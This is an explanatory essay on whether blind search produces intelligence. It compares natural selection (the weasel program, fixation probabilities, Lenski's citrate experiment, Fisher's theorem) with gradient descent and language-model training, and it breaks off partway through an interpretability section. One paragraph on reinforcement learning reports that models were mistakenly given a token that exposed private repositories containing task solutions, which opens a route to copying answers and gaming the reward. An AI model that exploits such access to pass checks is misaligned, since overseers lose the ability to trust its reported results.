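# Can blind search produce intelligence? Natural selection, gradient descent and the comparison between them

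## What is an optimisation process, and how can it work without a mind?

Optimisation is improvement by some measure, such as a lighter bridge, a timetable with fewer clashes, or a bacterium that digests a new sugar. An optimisation process is whatever causes the improvement. Often that is a person with a plan, but natural selection and gradient descent have produced many improvements without one. In natural selection, heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over the generations. This process produced brains, including human ones. Gradient descent trains today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the numbers inside a model, in the direction that reduces a measured error fastest. Both processes work through many small changes, and neither contains a representation of the final result. Whether such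 processes can produce intelligence depends on facts about biology and computing, and on what "blind" and "intelligence" mean.

### The parts of a search

Natural selection and gradient descent are easier to compare if we treat both as searches. A search moves through a space of possible designs, such as all DNA sequences of a certain length or all settings of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). It needs a way to change one design into another, a score or filter that favours better designs, and a memory, so that each change starts from what earlier rounds kept.

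*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) states this as three conditions: a system's features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and the present state is about as stable as recent ones. Arthur modelled these on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution, but left out populations and reproduction. A single object can therefore meet all three if it keeps changing but changes less readily once it is in a good state.

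Processes that fail to meet the conditions show why each is needed. Beads dropped through a stack of increasingly fine meshes end up sorted, but no new beads appear, so the sorting cannot build anything. Repeatedly guessing a lottery number involves variation and a test, but no progress carries over from one guess to the next. Memory is of little use if the score gives no partial credit. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995), gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card and 10,000 possible four-digit codes. A code with three correct digits fails just as one with none does, so the thief learns only which codes to skip.

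There is also a trade-off between change and memory. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, illustrate this with a crystal growing in a solution. If the solution is too hot, molecules leave the crystal's surface as readily as they settle on it. At absolute zero, nothing moves, so nothing can settle. Order builds up only at temperatures between these extremes.

### The weasel

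It is easy to underestimate how much the memory contributes. In *Accumulating small change*, a chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1986) considered how long a monkey at a typewriter would need to produce a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters and the typewriter has 27 keys, one for each capital letter and one for the space, so there are 27²⁸ possible lines, about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Dawkins estimated that his computer, typing each line at random from scratch, would need around 10³⁰ years, while the universe is a little over 10¹⁰ years old.

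He then changed the program. It still began with a random line, but it copied that line repeatedly with occasional random errors, compared every copy with the target, and bred the next generation from whichever copy came closest. After 30 generations the line read METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL. The program reached the target in generation 43, and two further runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first run lasted about half an hour, and rewriting the program in a faster language cut this to 11 seconds.

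A simpler version of the program, with one line instead of a litter of copies, shows why the number of tries falls so far. Each try picks one of the 28 positions at random, replaces its character with one of the 26 others, and keeps the change only if it corrects a wrong character. With *k* characters still wrong, a try succeeds with probability *k*/28 × 1/26 = *k*/728, so the average wait for the next success is 728/*k* tries. A random line has about one correct character, so *k* starts near 27, and the waits add up to 728 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/27), or roughly 2,800 tries. The total is this small because cumulative selection adds 27 waits, whereas single-step guessing multiplies 28 small probabilities. Dawkins's program needed only tens of generations because each generation tested many copies at once.

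Arthur compares random guessing with cumulative search for a target of *L* letters from an alphabet of *b*. Random guessing takes *b*ᴸ tries on average. If *p* is the chance of getting a given letter right on one try, cumulative search takes at most about *L*/*p* tries, even when the letters must fall into place in strict order. For the weasel line without spaces, which has 23 letters, at one guess a second, random guessing needs 10²⁵ years and cumulative search about ten minutes. Even a billion random guessers making a billion guesses each could expect to hit a target of only about 12 letters.

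Dawkins himself pointed out that the example is flawed because it has a fixed target. The program scores every copy against the finished phrase, while natural selection has no distant goal and works only through survival and reproduction in the present. The weasel program shows that small gains accumulate very quickly when selection favours each one. It doesn't show that useful small gains lie along the way to an eye or a brain, because it credits each correct letter regardless of the others, whereas in nature a small change may be useful only in combination with others.

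This kind of program does not need a fixed target phrase. In *Climbing Mount Improbable*, Dawkins described other people's simulations of spiders' webs, which scored each web by the flies it caught and did not specify a target web. Training a neural network (a model built from many simple connected units) is more like these simulations than the weasel program. Engineers measure the error in the network's outputs, which they call the loss, but have no correct set of parameters to compare with the network's own.

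### Blind, but not random

Here, a process works without a mind if nothing in it represents the goal, predicts where a change will lead, or understands why a change helps. Many ordinary processes are like this, such as Bickhard and Campbell's example of gravel on a road. Passing tyres throw the stones in no particular direction, but the stones collect at the edges because tyres do not reach them there.

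None of this makes such a process random. In the weasel program, the copying errors are random, but a fixed rule determines which copy to breed from. Dawkins called chance a minor ingredient of evolution, and thought that people who calculate the odds against a protein arising by luck confuse cumulative selection with single-step selection. The changes don't have to be random either. A thief who tries 0000, then 0001, then 0002 is systematic but has no idea what the right code is.

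The use of "blind" in this context comes largely from the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who in 1960 described creative thought as "blind variation and selective retention". He also held that every real gain in knowledge, and every improvement in the fit between a system and its environment, depends on producing variations without foreknowledge of which will work and then keeping the ones that do. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, likewise defines "blind" as lacking foresight or foreknowledge.

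Campbell argued that blind variation and selection underlie even problem-solving that does not look blind, such as when an animal sees a gap in a hedge and walks through it. In his account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* sets out, vision is a shortcut that replaces blind groping. Blind variation and selection produced the shortcut, and he thought that trial and error also goes on within vision itself. Bickhard and Campbell later argued more generally that if a process regularly satisfies some constraint, the reason is luck, selection or prior guidance. Luck does not explain regularity, and prior guidance must itself have come from luck or earlier selection.

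The reply is ingenious, but it makes the claim hard to test, since one can eventually trace any directed process back to an undirected one. It also leaves "blind" loosely defined. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, reports that Campbell offered examples and suggested criteria rather than a definition, never required variations to be random, and much later tried the word "unjustified" instead. Simonton, the theory's most prolific defender among psychologists, once equated blind with random himself and now considers that an error. He proposes measuring how "sighted" an idea is as *s* = *puv*, where *p* is the probability that the idea comes up at once, *u* is its eventual usefulness, and *v* is how far the person knew of that usefulness beforehand. Each runs from 0 to 1. The formula concerns human thinkers and would need adapting for genes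 or networks, but it makes blindness a matter of degree.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described what mindless processes achieve as "competence without comprehension". Termites build elaborate mounds without understanding the architecture, and a calculator adds correctly without understanding what a number is. Dennett applied the phrase both to natural selection and to its products. However, a search that comprehends nothing can still produce something that does, as natural selection apparently did with human beings. Dennett thought comprehension is built up gradually out of competences that lack it.

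### A definition from the outside

Campbell and Arthur both define their subject by its inner workings, whereas Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks at how a system behaves as a whole. Flint defines an optimising system as a physically closed system that includes both the thing being optimised and whatever is optimising it. Such a system tends to end up in a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the "basin of attraction", even if something disturbs it on the way. A team building a house qualifies, because the house still gets built if the timber is moved or some planks are stolen halfway through. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also qualifies, although nothing in the bowl could be called an optimiser. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a research note on a related definition, also allows for optimising systems that contain no optimiser.

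By this standard, a training run is an optimising system. The parameters move from a wide range of random starting values towards the relatively few settings with a low loss, and a small disturbance partway through usually does not stop them. Natural selection fits the definition well over short periods in a steady environment, but less well over long periods, because the environment changes and the target configurations change with it.

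Flint's definition has its own difficulties. It requires some way of measuring how small a set of configurations is. Almost every state of a living body eventually leads to death, but a dead body can have so many different configurations that they hardly form a small target. Some optimisation also involves no gradual approach, as when a program finds the lowest point of a simple curve by solving an equation. *Defining optimization*, a page on research into the theory of agents, says that no formal definition is generally accepted. Flint's is still useful here because we can use it to decide whether something is optimising without first deciding whether it is blind.

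### Does gradient descent belong?

It is debatable whether gradient descent is blind, because its steps have a direction. The gradient is a list of slopes that show how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The computer uses these slopes to adjust every parameter to reduce the loss, rather than trying out a batch of variants and discarding the failures.

Cziko classed backpropagation, the technique that computes the gradient in a neural network, as "instructionist" rather than selectionist. The environment shapes the result directly, with no selection among variants, much as a key can be cut from the marks that a lock leaves on a blank. He added that such a network can get stuck at a poor solution and may then need a new random start, which reintroduces blind variation. He was writing about the networks of 1995, so this second point may not hold to the same extent for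 modern ones.

Arthur includes gradient descent as an example because the parameters vary from step to step, states far from the optimum change quickly while states near it change slowly, and a small step size keeps each state close to the last. He admits that the gradient biases the variation, but sees little harm in including biased searches, which he compares with selective breeding. The comparison is weak because a breeder chooses which animals reproduce but not which mutations arise, whereas the gradient determines the change itself. The only randomness in a step comes from the sample of training data used to compute the gradient. Arthur says he included the example mostly to stimulate ideas, and it is useful mainly for that.

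Specifying what the process is blind to resolves much of the disagreement. Mutations arise regardless of their immediate effects, and most of those that have any effect are harmful. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates which small change will lower the loss on the current sample. But the slope at one point carries no information about what lies a thousand steps further on, and nothing in the procedure represents the abilities the network will eventually have. Gradient descent therefore fits Campbell's idea of blind variation poorly, but it is still search without foresight. "Blind search" in the wider sense covers both processes and means finding better solutions by trying or following local changes, with no foresight of where they lead.

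### What would count as intelligence

Intelligence is just as hard to define, and AI researchers commonly use two definitions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, weighting each by 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. Nobody can compute the sum exactly.

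François Chollet argued in 2019 that this kind of measure tracks the wrong thing, because enough built-in knowledge or practice can produce skill at almost any given task. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and its experience. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after millions of games has shown great skill at chess but not yet much intelligence.

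Whether blind search can produce intelligence may depend on whether one uses Legg and Hutter's standard or Chollet's. Suppose that training on a vast amount of text yields a model that performs well at hundreds of tasks. Under Legg and Hutter's standard, that breadth counts in full, however much training it took. Under Chollet's, one would have to discount the model's experience and look at how quickly it learns something unfamiliar. One would discount a spider's inherited skill at spinning webs in the same way. Two people could therefore agree on everything a trained system does and still disagree about whether the search had produced intelligence.

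Three arguments rest on the comparison between evolution and machine training. The evolutionary argument is that engineers can produce machine intelligence, since blind evolution produced human intelligence. The time argument is that no training run is long enough, since evolution needed billions of years. A broader objection is that no blind search could produce real intelligence, however long it ran.

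## How does natural selection build complex designs without foresight?

All three arguments depend on what natural selection can do. Its basic requirements are modest, and Lewontin, whose conditions Arthur adapted, listed three. Members of a population differ in their bodies or behaviour (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). If long-legged wolves catch more prey, raise more cubs and have long-legged cubs, the next generation will usually have longer legs on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* treats this as one cycle of a process that must repeat to explain adaptation.

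Animal and plant breeders predict the result of one turn with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is the selection differential, the difference between the average of the animals that breed and the average of the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up. It ranges from 0 to 1. *R* is the response, the change in the average over one generation. If wolves' legs average 60 cm, those of the wolves that breed average 62 cm, and heritability is 0.5, then the next generation's legs should average 61 cm. If heritability were zero, selection would not change the average.

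### The fate of a single mutation

New variation comes from mutations, which are mostly errors in copying DNA. Most new mutations disappear, even helpful ones, because an animal with a useful mutation may still die young or happen not to pass it on. Biologists call these random changes in a mutation's frequency genetic drift.

Suppose a mutation arises in one member of a population of 10,000 animals and leaves on average 1% more copies of itself per generation than the alternative version of the gene. Each animal carries two copies of every gene, so the mutation starts as one copy in 20,000. If the number of copies it leaves follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for rare chance events) with a mean of 1.01, the probability that it leaves none in the next generation is e^(−1.01), or about 36%. For a mutation with no effect, the probability is about 37%. As *Fixation Probabilities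 of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* points out, even a beneficial mutation faces this risk when it first appears, because it is so rare.

In 1927, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the probability π that a mutation with advantage *s* eventually spreads to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation. Each copy in the next generation starts a separate line of descent, and the mutation is lost only if every line dies out. This gives 1 − π = e^(−(1+*s*)π), and for small *s* the solution is π ≈ 2*s*. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of fixation, so on average it has to arise about 50 times before it spreads to the whole population.

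A beneficial mutation that does succeed spreads slowly. The magazine Discover gives a standard approximation for the time to fixation, (2/*s*) ln(2*N*) generations, where *N* is the number of animals. With *s* = 0.01 and *N* = 10,000, this comes to 200 × 9.9, or roughly 2,000 generations. The mutation takes about half of that time to become common and the other half to replace the last of the old version. Population size makes little difference because the formula uses its logarithm. In a population of a million, fixation would take about 2,900 generations.

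Population size matters much more to drift. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives a fuller formula for the probability of fixation, (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*ns*)), where *n* is the number of gene copies in the population. Among 1,000 copies, a slightly harmful mutation (*s* = −0.0001) is 90% as likely to become fixed as a mutation with no effect, so selection hardly opposes it. Among 20,000 copies, it is only about 7% as likely. Drift also limits how far selection can refine a trait, because the remaining improvements eventually become too slight for selection to outweigh chance.

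In a population that reproduces by simple copying, two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals compete, and one line of descent may displace the other. In a sexual population, recombination, the reshuffling of DNA when animals make eggs and sperm, can bring both mutations into a single descendant. *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes* models a case in which no individual has both mutations at first, and recombination brings them together while each is still spreading.

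### From a flat patch to an eye

The weasel program did not show whether a complex organ can be reached through small changes that are each useful. Nilsson and Pelger (1994) addressed this question for the optical parts of an eye in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent protective layer in front and dark pigment behind. They then changed one length, width or protein density at a time and required each change to increase the spatial detail the eye could detect, which they calculated from optics.

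The patch first sinks into a cup, whose walls block light from some directions, so the animal can tell where light comes from. The mouth of the cup then narrows, which sharpens the image as in a pinhole camera but also dims it. Protein gradually becomes denser near the opening, where it begins to bend the light and eventually forms a lens. The whole sequence took 1,829 steps of 1% each. Together they multiply to a factor of about 80 million (1.01¹⁸²⁹), equivalent to lengthening a 10 cm finger to 8,000 km.

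To convert steps into generations, Nilsson and Pelger used the breeder's equation with deliberately low values. They set heritability at 0.5 and a trait's standard deviation at 1% of its average, and assumed that the animals that bred exceeded the average by a hundredth of a standard deviation. These values make *S* 0.01% of the average and *R* 0.005%. At that rate, the whole transformation takes about 364,000 generations, or 364,000 years for a small animal that breeds once a year.

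Nilsson and Pelger's work is a theoretical model, as *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out, although people often describe it as a computer simulation. Nilsson and Pelger chose the evolutionary route themselves, and no virtual animals competed. Their calculation is good evidence that a continuous path of improvement exists and that weak selection could follow it quickly. However, it starts with light-sensitive cells already in place and assumes that sharper vision is always an advantage and that suitable heritable variation never runs out. It also leaves out the nerves and brain that an animal needs to use a sharper image.

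### Twelve flasks of bacteria

A modeller can assume a steady supply of useful variation, but a living population has to produce it. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a flask of fresh medium containing a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over between six and seven generations. They also freeze samples at intervals so they can later revive the ancestors and compare them with their descendants. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), the bacteria have passed through 82,000 generations.

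At first the populations changed in similar ways, such as evolving larger cells and starting to grow sooner after each transfer. But the flasks also held a second possible food, citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces this accident to a 1950 recipe that included far more citrate than the bacteria needed and that later laboratories never changed. The medium has about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose.

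For about 15 years, none of the twelve populations fed on citrate. After about 31,500 generations, one population produced a variant that could, and its descendants dominated the flask from about generation 33,000. When the experiment reached 80,000 generations, Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* still listed only one population as able to use citrate.

The delay might have occurred because the necessary mutation was very rare and could have appeared in any flask at any time, or because it depended on earlier mutations in that population. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by reviving frozen bacteria from different stages and letting them evolve again. If the mutation were merely rare, bacteria from every stage should have been equally likely to produce it. Instead, 13 of the 270 clones they replayed gave rise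 to citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that none arose among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations.

Leon and colleagues later inserted the crucial change into the ancestor and 23 of its descendants, then competed each altered strain against a matching strain without it. The change seems to have given the ancestor a fitness advantage of about 1%, although that is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. In the strain where it originally succeeded, the advantage was only about 2%. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 descendants, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%.

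Leon and colleagues conclude that competition blocked the change early on. Mutations that improved growth on glucose offered larger gains, and some of the resulting strains could no longer benefit from taking up citrate. The change succeeded only after further mutations restored its benefit and adaptation to glucose slowed. This slowdown gave weak citrate users time to improve before rivals eliminated them.

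Researchers dispute how much of this is peculiar to the experiment. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question whether citrate use is so hard to evolve. In earlier work, their group selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained mutants within 12 to 100 generations. The two sets of results are compatible because Lenski's team moved their bacteria to a new flask every 24 hours. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, found that a strain with only the first citrate mutation did not begin to grow on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out. Earlier mutations did affect what could evolve in these flasks, but the same step may be much easier under a different routine.

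### What selection cannot do

Biologists often picture evolution as movement across a landscape, where each point is a possible design and its height is the design's fitness. Selection moves a population uphill. If every small change leads down, the population is at a local optimum, and selection will tend to keep it there even if there is a much higher peak across the valley. The 11 strains in which citrate uptake was harmful had this problem. A rich source of food was available, but the first step towards using it made them worse competitors. Drift can sometimes carry a population across a shallow valley, and a change in the environment can alter the landscape, but neither is guided by where the higher peaks are.

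Selection also has to work with what earlier selection left behind. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have their nerve fibres behind the retina and so have no blind spot. An engineer could redesign the vertebrate eye, but a lineage could change it this way only through a series of working intermediates, each able to compete with existing eyes.

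New abilities therefore often come from old parts. Blount and colleagues found that the citrate users relied on a gene *E. coli* already had for bringing citrate into the cell. *E. coli* uses this gene to ferment citrate without oxygen, but the gene is normally switched off when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed one copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. Extra copies of this arrangement later strengthened the ability to use citrate. Biologists call such a change of use exaptation. François Jacob was referring to this opportunism when he described organisms as "a patchwork of odd sets" in 1977.

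A system patched together from existing parts can work badly. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports on citrate-using bacteria that evolved for another 2,500 generations, some with citrate as their only food. The bacteria adapted quickly in several respects, but many cells died and some populations appeared to lose fitness. Their metabolism still seemed poorly suited to living on citrate.

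### Does evolution optimise anything?

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It states that the rate at which fitness increases equals the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much organisms differ in fitness for genetic reasons. Since a variance cannot be negative, many readers took the theorem to mean that a population's average fitness always rises. If it did, evolution would have an objective in almost the same sense as a training run does.

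That reading is wrong. As Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, explains, the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* separates this part from the rest. If type *i* makes up a fraction *pᵢ* of the population and has fitness *fᵢ*, here meaning its growth rate, then average fitness changes at the rate

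Σ (d*pᵢ*/d*t*) *fᵢ* + Σ *pᵢ* (d*fᵢ*/d*t*)

The first sum comes from changes in how common each type is, and it equals the variance in fitness. The second comes from changes in the fitness of the types themselves, and it can be negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

Some bacteria release an enzyme that digests food for every cell nearby. Suppose a fraction *p* of a population makes the enzyme, and that non-producers have a fitness of 1 + 5*p*, while producers have a fitness of 5*p* because making the enzyme lowers their fitness by 1. When half the population are producers, the two fitnesses are 3.5 and 2.5, with an average of 3 and a variance of 0.25. Selection favours non-producers, so the first sum is +0.25, equal to the variance, as Fisher's theorem states. But as producers become rarer, there is less digested food for everyone, and the second sum is −1.25. Average fitness therefore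 falls at a rate of 1, and it keeps falling until the producers are gone. It is then 1, compared with 5 in a population made up entirely of producers.

This is frequency-dependent selection, in which the fitness of a type depends on how common it and its rivals are. It can also preserve two types side by side, so that neither is simply the best. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) describes how bacteria in the citrate flask that could not use citrate survived for more than 10,000 generations on glucose and on substances that the citrate users released, before dying out.

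Fisher knew that average fitness doesn't always rise. He included terms for crowding and for what he called the deterioration of the environment, such as a worsening climate or better-adapted competitors. Grafen's version adds terms for new mutations and for stabilising selection, which favours intermediate values of a trait over extremes. A population can therefore adapt continually over a long period without becoming fitter on average.

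Grafen nevertheless defends the idea that organisms maximise fitness, as a claim about individuals rather than the population average. Biologists regularly explain an animal's behaviour by asking what would maximise its reproductive success, and his "formal Darwinism" project tries to justify this practice by linking the mathematics of gene frequencies to the mathematics of optimisation. Roughly, if every organism is doing as well as it can with the options open to it, selection has nothing left to improve, and if some are doing better than others, selection favours their genes. *The purpose of adaptation* similarly interprets Fisher's theorem to mean that natural selection leads organisms to appear as if their purpose were to maximise fitness, although they may not fully achieve it.

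Genetics can prevent a population from reaching the best design. Where malaria is common, having one copy of the sickle-cell gene is better than having none because it protects against the disease, but two copies cause a serious illness. When both parents have one copy, on average only half of their children will also have exactly one, so selection cannot produce a population in which everyone has the best combination. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in Grafen's project, acknowledges that the earlier results on fitness maximisation needed further assumptions about genetics, and it does not extend those results to its more general setting. Grafen's links therefore support "as if maximising fitness" as a good working assumption for many traits, but not as a law that holds for every population.

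Evolution can be called an optimiser in the sense that selection tends to spread heritable variants that reproduce better under present conditions. When those conditions stay fairly steady, populations are large enough to limit drift, and small improvements are available, selection can build organs that work extremely well. This does not mean that evolution has a fixed objective or that average fitness must rise. Selection favours greater intelligence only when it brings an animal more surviving offspring than using the same energy for something else would.

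## How does gradient descent train a network nobody designed in detail?

Engineers give a training run the explicit objective that evolution lacks, by choosing a formula for the loss before the run starts.

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers representing a piece of text or an image into numbers representing a prediction. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The next layer takes these results as its inputs. Without a rule of this kind, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, and until training gives them useful values, the predictions are little better than random guesses.

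In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives an unusually full account of how it trained a family of language models. The largest has 379 billion parameters and uses about 24 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active at a time.

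### One step by hand

The smallest possible network has one parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input *x* by *w*. Suppose the input is 2, the correct output is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The network's output is 2, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the squared error, it is 4² = 16.

With one parameter, the gradient is a single slope. For this loss, calculus gives 2*x*(*wx* − 6), which is 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* would lower the loss. The update rule is

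new *w* = *w* − (learning rate × gradient)

where the learning rate is a small number that the engineer chooses. With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the squared error to about 2.07. The steps get shorter as the slope flattens, and *w* settles towards 3, where the output is correct and the gradient is zero.

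With a learning rate of 0.3, the error would have grown. The first step would have taken *w* to 5.8, well past 3, and raised the squared error to 31.36. The second would have overshot in the other direction and nearly doubled the error again.

### All the slopes at once

Gradient descent requires the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. Backpropagation computes all these slopes in a single backward pass. Finding them by changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the network would take 379 billion extra runs per step for K2-Horizon's largest model.

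It does so with the chain rule from calculus, which states that when one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, the rates of change multiply. Suppose a network has two parameters in a row. It computes *h* = *ax* and then the output *y* = *bh*. Let *x* be 2, *a* be 1.5, *b* be 1 and the correct output again be 6. Then *h* and *y* are both 3, and the squared error is 9. Backpropagation starts from the loss, which changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 6) = −6 as *y* increases. Multiplying −6 by *h* gives the slope for *b*, which is −18. Multiplying −6 by *b* gives the slope for *h*, and multiplying that by *x* gives the slope for *a*, which is −12. Both calculations use the same −6, and in a deep network each layer similarly reuses the results from the layers after it. As *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) explains, this order suits machine learning because a network has a huge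 number of parameters but only one loss.

Computing the gradient takes less than a fixed multiple of the computation needed to run the function once, and that multiple does not depend on the number of parameters. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the "cheap gradient principle". *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the multiple below 6 and typically between 2 and 3.

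For language models, How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives a figure at the top of that range. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The backward pass takes 2 FLOP to compute the slope for the weight and another 2 to compute the slope for the weight's input, which the previous layer uses. The total is 6 FLOP, three times as many as in the forward pass. By this rule, pre-training K2-Horizon's largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

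The backward pass saves arithmetic but requires more memory, because it uses intermediate results from the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a 64-layer model processing 4 million tokens at once would have to store about 84 terabytes of these results. Engineers usually store only some of them and recompute the rest.

### Sampling the data

The loss engineers want to reduce is an average over all the training text. Computing its exact gradient would mean running the network on all of that text for every step. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient at each step from a random sample, or batch. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in batches of about 33.5 million, which gave it 450,000 steps. A different batch at any step would have given a somewhat different direction, but these sampling errors partly cancel out over many steps.

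In practice, engineers refine the update rule. The K2 Team used a popular version, AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares. The first average smooths out some of the noise, and the second gives each parameter its own step size. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that an earlier Kimi model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with MuonClip, a different optimiser that the model's developers designed. Both methods rely on gradients from points the network has already visited.

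### From predicting text to solving tasks

A language model's training begins with pre-training, in which the network processes a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that actually follows. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to that token. K2-Horizon's larger models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so assigning them all equal probability would give a loss of about 12.4. Assigning the correct token a probability of one half would give a loss of 0.69.

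*K2-Horizon* attributes most of the model's knowledge and general language ability to this stage, which also uses most of the computation. The team then continued training with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and raised the length of passage the model could handle from about 8,000 tokens to more than 500,000.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, scores the model's attempts at tasks. In the form *DéjàQ* (2026) describes, a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running the model's code through a set of tests. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

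The K2 Team had the model make between 8 and 128 attempts at each task. The model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. Gradient descent makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. It follows the slope of the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't need a slope for the tests, which only pass or fail.

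This stage comes closer than pre-training to Campbell's blind variation and selective retention. The model's attempts supply the variation, and the reward selects among them. However, the attempts are far from arbitrary, because pre-training has already made sensible ones more likely. As with the bank-card thief's guesses, failures alone don't show which attempt was better. If every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same score, so the K2 Team's algorithm discards the group. On some tasks the team therefore gave partial credit, so that two unsuccessful attempts could receive different scores.

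The team trained five specialist copies of its largest model in this way, one each for search, office-style knowledge work, software tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged their parameters into one model and trained it further on demonstrations of tasks it still handled badly.

### What people choose and what the search finds

People chose the architecture, which has 61 layers in the largest K2-Horizon model, and the training text, loss, optimiser and rewards. They made some of these choices by trial and error. To decide on a batch size, the K2 Team trained three small models with two batch sizes and tried nine learning rates for each. Halving the batch size reduced the final training loss by between 2.7% and 5.1%, so the team halved the batch size it had planned for the largest model. The benefit was less clear on text outside the training set, where the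 improvement was at most 1.1% and one of the three models did slightly worse.

A reward does not guarantee the behaviour its designers intend. During reinforcement learning, the K2 Team gave its models a password-like token for the code-hosting site GitHub. By mistake, the token also gave access to the team's private repositories, where the models could find solutions to their tasks. Checking only the final answer cannot show whether a model solved the task or copied a solution.

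Gradient descent sets the values of the parameters, which determine the internal steps the model takes to reach its answers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes the same distinction between the rules of training, which engineers design, and the behaviours that emerge. An engineer can inspect all 379 billion numbers in K2-Horizon's largest model, but reading them does not reveal how the model completes a sentence. Finding that out takes separate research, known as interpretability.

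### A counting mechanism nobody wrote

One of the best-documented examples is how a language model decides where to break a line. Much of the text that language models learn from, such as source code and old emails, has lines of limited width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a list of code numbers for tokens, and tokens vary in length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic investigated how the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, solves this problem. They tested it on prose with line widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

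In one example, lines have a limit of 50 characters and the current line ends with "also called", at character 42. The next word, "aluminum", has eight letters and needs a space before it, which would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model predicts a line break. When the sentence is about tin instead, the word fits and the model continues the line.

To find the mechanism, the researchers used a dictionary of 10 million "features", patterns of activity inside the model that another network had learned to pick out. They then drew an attribution graph, which traces how some features strengthen or weaken others on the way to a prediction. The technique, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, builds these graphs from a replacement model that approximates the original and is easier to interpret. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model that needs testing.

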